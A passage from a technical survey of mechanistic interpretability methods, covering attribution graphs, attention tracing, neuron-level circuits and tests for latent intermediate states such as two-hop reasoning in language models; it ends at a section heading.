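Chen and colleagues use only a forward pass to trace each component's contribution to the answer. They hold attention weights and neuron activations at their values from that pass, then work backwards through the sums. On the John-and-Mary circuit, this method recovered three connections that path patching had established. For each connection, the expected type of head appeared in at least 95% of the traces, with a median rank of 3 or better.

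Components in the first layer received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the task. On control prompts without the task, components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency of those in the first layer barely changed. A component can therefore make a large contribution on one prompt because it contributes about the same amount on any prompt. Comparing its contribution on a second prompt helps to rule this out.

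### Attribution graphs

Patching shows that a head or position matters, but not what it represents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by replacing the model's MLP neurons with trained features and drawing the connections between them. Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, and can write to the output of the MLP in that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

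$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises the gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output. It also penalises feature activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each token. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Because a feature can write to many layers, it can represent information that would otherwise appear as a chain of near-copies, one per layer.

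The researchers then adapt the replacement to one prompt. Its reconstruction is imperfect, and in an 18-layer research model even the best version predicted the same next word as the original only half the time. They therefore add back whatever the features missed at each layer and token. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can see that something unexplained affected the answer but can't trace it further back. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt. The result matches the original model's activations and logits exactly on this prompt, though it may compute them by different mechanisms.

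With those parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The weight of the edge from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The connection strength $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all linear paths from the source's output to the target's input, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Suppose a target has three inputs. One feature has activation 4 and connection strength 0.5, another has activation 2 and connection strength −0.3, and an error node contributes 0.4. The edges are 2.0, −0.6 and 0.4, and their sum, 1.8, is the target's activation before the threshold.

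Connection strengths alone can be misleading, although they would describe the model on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that features often have strong connections to others that are never active at the same time. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed many of these, but also promoted some extremely weak connections.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through others. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain 20% less of the behaviour than the full graph. Since hundreds of nodes remain, the researchers label them and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". No automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

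One of their examples is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Three features on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers group the features into one supernode. This supernode promotes features for writing a D in the acronym, which join the equivalent features for A and G in promoting "say DAG" features. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for one word, the features for its initial became weaker, as the graph predicted.

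The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which words the heads attend to, which the graph misses because it holds attention patterns fixed. Their interventions also held these patterns fixed, so they couldn't detect this effect either.

### Why a head attends to a particular word

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills in this missing part. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original kind of graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how the model found it.

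A head's attention score multiplies the vector at the attending position (the query side) with the vector at the attended position (the key side). If both vectors are sums of features, the score before softmax splits into one term for each pair:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{f}\sum_{g} a_f\, a_g\, \left(v_f\, W_{QK}\, v_g^{\top}\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $f$ runs over the features at position $i$ and $g$ over those at position $j$, and $v$ is a feature's direction. The largest terms show which combinations of features made the head attend there. A second calculation gives each head's share of an edge in the graph, so the researcher knows which heads to examine.

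That share is hard to compute when an edge spans many layers. If information can pass through any of 20 heads or skip them at each of 10 layers, there are 21¹⁰ possible paths, about 17 trillion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a vector from a few active features, for the residual stream at every layer. Edges then run only between neighbouring layers, so no path along an edge passes through more than one head. However, the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only very close to the prompt.

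For "Aunt Sally", the important heads combined a general preference for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. This search is looser than that of the textbook induction head, which matches the exact previous word. Removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" from the attention calculation of these heads made the model predict generic aunt names instead. Getting this effect required changing 3 to 10% of all heads. Freezing the attention of the remaining heads cut that number by more than half, which suggests that later heads normally compensate.

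The researchers also used the method to study how Haiku checks a stated colour. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. Each group passes on a different signal. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to compute "yellow" first, as a latent state, and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

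Softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the positions, so a full explanation would also cover why the head gave little attention to the other words. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative terms at those positions, but still have to find the important ones by hand.

### Which units to use

All of these methods require choosing a unit. Attention heads and whole MLP layers are easy to list, but each does many unrelated jobs across different texts. Neurons are smaller, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) repeats the usual objection that they are polysemantic. If superposition is the cause, researchers have to train a second network to recover the features. Transcoder features also make tracing easier because each one reads the input to an MLP and writes to its output, so connections between features don't have to pass through the nonlinear functions of the original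 neurons.

Sceptics object that the second network isn't the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a good sparse autoencoder at one layer usually made a language model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Arora and colleagues add that trained features leave uninterpretable errors. One concept can also be split over several features, and the features need further training to follow a model as it changes. Plausible labels are weak evidence too, because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out, sparse autoencoders can yield convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Probes and even some causal analyses can do the same, so switching to neurons would not remove the problem.

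There is a mathematical reason to study individual neurons. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so replacing the neurons with arbitrary mixtures of them would change the computation. The residual stream has no such step. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) therefore calls neurons a "privileged" basis, but adds that a privileged axis need not stand for a single concept.

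#### A hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested how many neurons a model needs for choosing between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They used four sentence templates and Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. For each template they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated the top ones on 40 new pairs. They replaced the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average over a dataset, and compared the logit difference $m$ with that of the full model:

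$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all neurons averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all neurons averaged})}$$

Faithfulness has the same form as the recovery score. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect faithfulness. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse-autoencoder features partly because the comparisons used the MLP's output coordinates, which mix the neurons' contributions together. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger.

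This result shows that the part of the computation that depends on grammatical number is concentrated in a few neurons. These 100 neurons do not implement English grammar by themselves, since the averaged neurons still supply whatever the sentences have in common, and the attention heads still run. The study also found neurons for the step from a city to its state, which is relevant to latent states.

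#### The case for neurons in general

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that this holds far beyond grammar. A neuron can add its output vector or subtract it, depending on the sign of its activation, and each sign is called a "neuron pole". Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. The essay explains many apparently unrelated responses as offshoots of one original function. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

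The companion study by Tigges and colleagues examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

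In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's figure also left out an expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. These results mean that a complete account of even one token would involve a great many neurons. They are consistent with the circuit of 100 neurons, because preserving every prediction on ordinary text is far more demanding than preserving one choice in a set of similar sentences.

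*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (Testingthewaters, 2026) raises the concern that the results might depend on the texts Goodfire used, while people most want interpretability for unfamiliar inputs such as malicious prompts, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot.

#### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that researchers have focused too much on what makes a neuron fire. Their work, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also examines what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

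In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Moving neurons' outputs to other layers showed that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This would make it possible to compare neurons from different layers directly, without training a separate dictionary for each layer. In an analysis of factual recall, the neurons involved usually represented related concepts, even when many neurons contributed.

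The 1% figure describes what a neuron adds at one moment, so a neuron could still add different things in different contexts, for example by switching sign. The readings also depend on the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average used to compute this lens, and they describe a new version that mostly discards those gradients.

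#### Pieces of weight matrices

Neurons and trained features both describe activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights instead. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how far the input points along the direction $V_c$ and outputs $U_c$ scaled by that amount. The matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

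Many sets of pieces add up to the original weights, so the training looks for one in which only a few pieces are necessary on any given input. The model should then give the same output when researchers remove any combination of the unnecessary pieces, wholly or in part. Random removals would miss the combinations that change the output most, so the training searches for those. This is meant to prevent a false explanation in which supposedly inactive pieces cancel one another out.

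The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and less prone to splitting one concept into several. In attention layers, a piece often spanned several heads, which suggests that a single head can be the wrong unit even for a simple operation like attending to the previous token. The researchers also edited by hand the weights of the part of the model that predicts emotions. The model is tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how well the method would work on one large enough to answer the Kyoto prompt.

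### Choosing a method

Patching is the easiest way to start if a good contrast prompt exists, since it needs no training and works on the original model. The compute it needs grows with the number of places to test. Gradient methods need only a few passes and work on neurons without extra training. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, but one transcoder can then be used on any number of prompts. They make most sense for a model that many people will study, or for a prompt with no natural contrast. Query-key tracing needs a trained dictionary at every layer, and parameter decomposition requires breaking up the whole model first.

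Reducing training can also lower quality. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The suspected route matters as much as the budget:

| Suspected route | Where to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from the prompt | Patch heads, then trace queries and keys | A few heads may do the copying, and the open question is how they find the right word |
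| Recall from the weights | Rank MLP neurons with gradients | The answer enters through the MLPs, and whole layers are too coarse |
| Latent state | Patch each position, then draw an attribution graph | Patching narrows down the place, and the graph may show the intermediate result as a node |
| Candidate set | Attribution graph, or the outputs of neurons | A logit difference between two words misses the other candidates |
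| Abstraction | Neurons or trained features on several versions of the prompt | The same unit should appear in each version |
| Gate | Patch in both directions, then patch paths | A gate may be necessary without being sufficient, and frozen attention patterns can hide it |

Without a clear hypothesis, a reasonable order is to rank neurons and heads with a one-pass method, patch the top few dozen in both directions, and train new features only if the remaining components make no sense. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a related move by Anthropic's team from trying to break models down completely to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. For a single prompt, a partial map is often enough, as long as it includes the component whose role the next experiment will test.

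## Testing for an intermediate result

To show that a model uses a latent state, a researcher has to establish that the model computes the intermediate value and that later steps depend on it. The main test is to replace that value with another, as in the earlier swap of Japan for Poland, and check whether the answer changes to match.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Claude 3.5 Haiku and grouped its features by hand. In simplified form, the graph has two branches that meet:

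$$\text{Dallas} \to \text{Texas} \to \text{say Austin} \leftarrow \text{say a capital} \leftarrow \text{capital}$$

The "say a capital" features promote the names of capitals in general, and the "say Austin" features promote that one word.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal activation:

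- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

We would expect this result from two separate branches. But some of the agreement comes from the method, which holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Changes in the model's output are not guaranteed to match, and the researchers treat them as the most important evidence. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

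Inhibiting the "Texas" features doesn't establish what they represent, because suppressing features that only signalled "somewhere in the United States" might also make "Austin" less likely. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that led through California to Sacramento. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The Dallas prompt mentions neither California nor Sacramento, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features they had activated.

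Swaps with other places also worked, but some needed a stronger injection. In those cases, the inserted features represented places that are not US states, which the researchers suggest fit less naturally into the circuit this prompt activates. A swap that needs a strong injection is weaker evidence because it may create activations that ordinary text never produces.

The swap also does not show that the model relies only on the intermediate result "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin exists alongside the two-step route, and other experiments are needed to measure how much each contributes.

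### The same task in single neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the task on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using individual neurons instead of trained features. They wrote 50 questions of the same form. For the Dallas question, they used their gradient method to find 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens. They chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

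These groups closely match those in Haiku, a different model from a different company. The labels fit individual neurons less closely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". People also chose the 23 neurons with the earlier study in mind, so the match is less surprising than if an automatic method had produced the groups.

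The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer. When they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

By scaling a single "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal activation, the researchers could flip the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This fits the two-step route well, because the result of the first step comes out if the second step fails. But a state's name is also a natural wrong answer to a question about a state, so the flip would not be convincing alone. The neuron experiments did not include a swap like the one from Texas to California. Merin did a similar test in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, where swapping the country changed the answer to another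 country's capital.

### Two-hop questions in general

Researchers call questions like this two-hop questions and the unstated middle item the bridge entity. Early studies found that models were weaker at the second hop. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested whether describing the bridge entity made a model recall it, and whether stronger recall made the final answer more consistent with what the model knew about that entity. They found substantial evidence for the first hop but only moderate evidence for the second. In *Hopping Too Late*, also from 2024, Biran and colleagues suggested that a model may identify the bridge entity so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the fact it needs next. When they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, the model could answer many questions it had previously failed.

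A correct answer is weak evidence of two hops if the first and last items often appeared together in the training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions where this might have happened, as well as cases where a model could guess the answer. The best models could still combine the two facts in 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. Success on the Kyoto and Dallas prompts is therefore weak evidence about how models handle other kinds of two-hop questions.

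Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out shortcuts by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on fictional facts. The models could combine two of these facts without writing out their reasoning if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* reports that they failed completely if they had learned the facts separately. They could still combine separately learned facts by writing out the intermediate step in a chain of thought.

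Training models from scratch suggests that the skill is hard to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops (*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*). The training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers grew linearly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested larger models on one of the simplest two-hop questions. The prompt gave three birth years, three statements each linking two people born in the same year, and a question. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of that improvement over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

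The largest commercial models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" He chose facts with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
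|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's reasoning mode cannot be turned off, so Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. He acknowledges a small chance that this check missed some hidden reasoning.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no information about the question, but it raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Filler gives the model more positions to compute at but no more layers, so the number of layers can't be the only limit.

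Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times with no chain of thought. In one group of questions, the model has to find the airport that serves a city, identify the inventor who gave the airport its name, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The versions differ in how they identify the city:

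| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani tentatively suggests that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through the same layers more than once. Looping would give it another chance to look up facts stored in early layers, which the models in *Hopping Too Late* lacked. The test was informal, and nobody looked inside the model.

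All of these scores measure the model's answers. Carefully filtered questions make a memorised shortcut unlikely, but they don't show whether the model represents the bridge entity, or where. As a first step, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the logit lens to a model trained on two-hop questions. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation. The researchers inferred that the vector there may contain what the second hop needs, but only an intervention can test this hypothesis.

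### Unspoken concepts in the J-space

Anthropic ran such interventions on its own production models and published the results in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with a shorter summary in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives each word a direction at each layer. Moving an activation along that direction generally makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. The J-space consists of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

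One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged "spider" and "ant" in the activation $h$:

$$h' = h + V\,(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The two columns of $V$ are the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", and $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The vector $c$ contains the amounts of the two directions in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap. Everything outside these two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

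On 50 two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random alternative from the same category made the matching answer rank first in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results are much broader causal evidence than a single Dallas prompt. The failures are harder to interpret because the model may have used a direct route, or the lens direction may have been a poor match for the model's representation of that concept.

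#### Could the swap have carried the answer?

The direction for "ant" might already partly encode "6", just as the California features might partly encode "Sacramento". A successful swap would then not be evidence of a second step. The researchers checked this by swapping either the intermediate concept or the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer. If both kinds of swap had worked by changing the answer directly, they should have taken effect at the same depth.

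A longer calculation shows the order of the steps more directly. When Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 topped the lens's ranking first, followed by 42 at a later layer and 49 in the last layers. Activation patching confirmed that the values affected the answer at those layers.

The researchers also tested how much of the intermediate's representation affects the answer. For each of 90 two-hop questions, they averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same intermediate, and subtracted the average over all intermediates. Only 10 to 15% of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. Yet swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of cases. So most of the intermediate's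 measured representation has little direct influence on the answer.

#### The same concept in different tasks

If the model stores a country once and uses it for many questions, the same swap should change the answer to all of them. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Sonnet 4.5 answered three prompts with China's capital, language and continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words, which appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap.

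A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting how the model does a task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and replaced the language's name with another inside the model. When they changed "Spanish" to "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all of these tasks.

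Removing the J-space also affects some tasks much more than others. The researchers deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, two-hop accuracy fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely declined. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, perhaps because the written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise hold internally.

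### States that change along a sequence

"Texas" and "spider" are fixed facts, but a latent state can also change as a sequence unfolds. The classic example is a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model was never given the board, but probes could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes were enough if the pieces were labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

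The moves in Othello determine the board exactly. In other sequences, the visible symbols give only partial evidence about a hidden state, and the best possible predictor keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state. A hidden Markov model is the standard mathematical example. It moves between hidden states with fixed transition probabilities $T_{ij}$, and in state $i$ it produces symbol $x$ with probability $E_{ix}$. After symbol $x_t$, the belief $b_t$ becomes

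$$b_{t+1}(j) = \frac{\sum_i b_t(i)\, E_{i x_t}\, T_{ij}}{\sum_i b_t(i)\, E_{i x_t}}$$

Suppose a process has four equally likely states, which produce symbol A with probabilities of 78%, 3%, 3% and 10%. If A appears, the probability that the process was in the first state rises from 25% to 83%. With the transition probabilities in the study described next, the probability that it is in that state one step later is 61%.

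In 2024, Shai and colleagues showed that the residual stream of a transformer can represent the geometry of such beliefs. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether one can also describe the model as moving between a few discrete states. It used two-layer transformers and a process with four hidden states, for which the correct answers are known. The process's symbols revealed its state clearly in the easy version, less clearly in the medium version and hardly at all in the hard one.

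The researcher sorted activations into four clusters and estimated how often the model moved from one cluster to another. For the intervention, he replaced an activation with the average activation of a chosen cluster and compared the model's prediction with the true distribution for that state. All numbers in the table are KL divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
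|---|---|---|---|
| **Error in the estimated transitions** | | | |
| Trained model | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained model | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled clusters | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| **Distance from the chosen state's prediction** | | | |
| No intervention | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Correct cluster inserted | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Wrong cluster inserted | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

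In the easy version, the clusters recovered the state well, but those from an untrained model did almost as well. The visible symbols nearly reveal the state, so even random weights preserve enough information to recover it. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version. In the hard version, inserting the correct cluster worked no better than inserting the wrong one, even though the model's predictions were close to optimal. The model probably represents a smoothly varying belief there rather than four distinct states.

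Linear probes did not reveal this difference. They recovered the beliefs well in all three versions, with an $R^2$ between 0.78 and 0.93 (1 would be perfect), but probes on the untrained model did about as well. The models are tiny, and the clustering method was given the true number of states, so a similar test on ordinary language would be much harder.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some experimental models have extra room for intermediate results. Instead of writing a chain of thought in words, they feed a vector back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps. This is called latent chain of thought. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* examined one such method, CODI, which trains a model to imitate the internal effect of a written chain of thought. The researchers used a three-layer transformer with six hidden steps and gave it sequences such as

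$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_2 = s_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 3, 4 and 6, the intermediate value $s_2$ is 13 and the answer $s_3$ is 29, because 79 leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 50.

The logit lens could read $s_2$ at all six hidden steps, with an average probability between 36 and 71%. To find out where it mattered, the researchers changed $x_2$ and then restored activations from the original run. Restoring the vector at the marker that opens the hidden steps brought back the right answer in every case after the second layer. Restoration worked in about 80% of cases at the first hidden step, in about 70% at the second in the earlier layers, and never from the third step onwards. Inserting activations from a prompt with the same $x_3$ but a different $s_2$ changed the answer mainly at the opening marker and the first two steps. So the model uses $s_2$,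 but the value stays readable at positions where replacing it no longer has any effect.

The last input, $x_3$, takes a largely direct route to the answer position, where the model combines it with $s_2$. Both intermediate values appeared in problems with three hops, but usually only the last one or two intermediate values appeared in problems with four or more.

The choice of modulus helps explain this. With a modulus of 50, many steps erase information by merging states. If the multiplier is 10, for example, the states 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31, so the model no longer has to track which of them it had. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge states. With a prime modulus such as 41, no step merges states, and the answer depends on the whole history. Accuracy dropped sharply in this case, and on long sequences even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. The same pattern appeared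 in a task without arithmetic, where the researchers could directly control how many steps merged states.

### Values that are readable but unused

The most common mistake in testing for a latent state is to stop once a probe has found it. Darade and Thorat's *Represented Is Not Computed* shows how convincing the misleading evidence can be. They trained ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ says which digit:

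$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 45 in base 7 is 63, because 45 = 6 × 7 + 3, so digit 0 is 3 and digit 1 is 6. The model might follow the formula by computing $B^D$, dividing $N$ by it, rounding down and taking the remainder modulo $B$.

The models answered 99.83% of new questions correctly. Probes seemed to confirm this sequence of steps, although they recovered some of the intermediate values nearly as well from networks with random weights. In the trained models, a linear probe at the position of $D$ recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A linear formula applied directly to $N$, $B$ and $D$ had an $R^2$ of only 0.25 and 0.50, so the network had made these values much easier to recover linearly.

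The researchers then replaced what the answer positions read from the position of $D$ with what they would have read on another prompt. They did this at every layer. If this route carried the quotient, a prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ should have changed the answer:

| What differed in the other prompt | Kept the original answer | Gave the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
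| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions thus used only $D$ from a vector that also contained the quotient. The unused values may arise because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Weights that help combine the inputs at the answer positions may produce similar values elsewhere as a by-product.

Darade and Thorat limit their claim to the routes they tested. They didn't work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, so the model might still compute something like the quotient there.

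The same mistake can affect claims about latent chain of thought. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared CODI and a related method, Coconut, with a control that replaces the fed-back vectors with learned "pause" tokens. The control can't pass a result from one hidden step into the next as a new input. Even so, the logit lens decoded correct intermediate results from it more often than from CODI. On questions about paths through a graph, the control also reproduced a pattern that earlier researchers had read as evidence that Coconut explores several paths at once.

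Removing the hidden steps when the models answered gave very different results for the two tasks:

| Model, built on GPT-2 small | Arithmetic: with steps | Without | Graph paths: with steps | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Pause tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Coconut with a disturbed training order | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |

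On the graph questions, most models did just as well without the hidden steps. A model might still use the steps when they are present and fall back on another route when they are missing, so the researchers also ran activation patching. Patching in the hidden steps from a clean run had no effect on the graph questions, but in arithmetic it often restored much of the original output. The model in the last row of the table shows why removal alone is not a reliable test. It did better at arithmetic without its hidden steps, yet patching showed that they strongly influenced its output when they were present.

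## Testing for several candidates and a selection

One hypothesis about candidate sets is that Coconut explores several paths at once. Researchers have proposed the same kind of route for names in a sentence, items in a list, multiple-choice options and rhymes. To test for such a route, they have to distinguish between a spread of output probabilities, several candidates represented inside the model, and a mechanism that compares or eliminates those candidates.

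### What each claim requires

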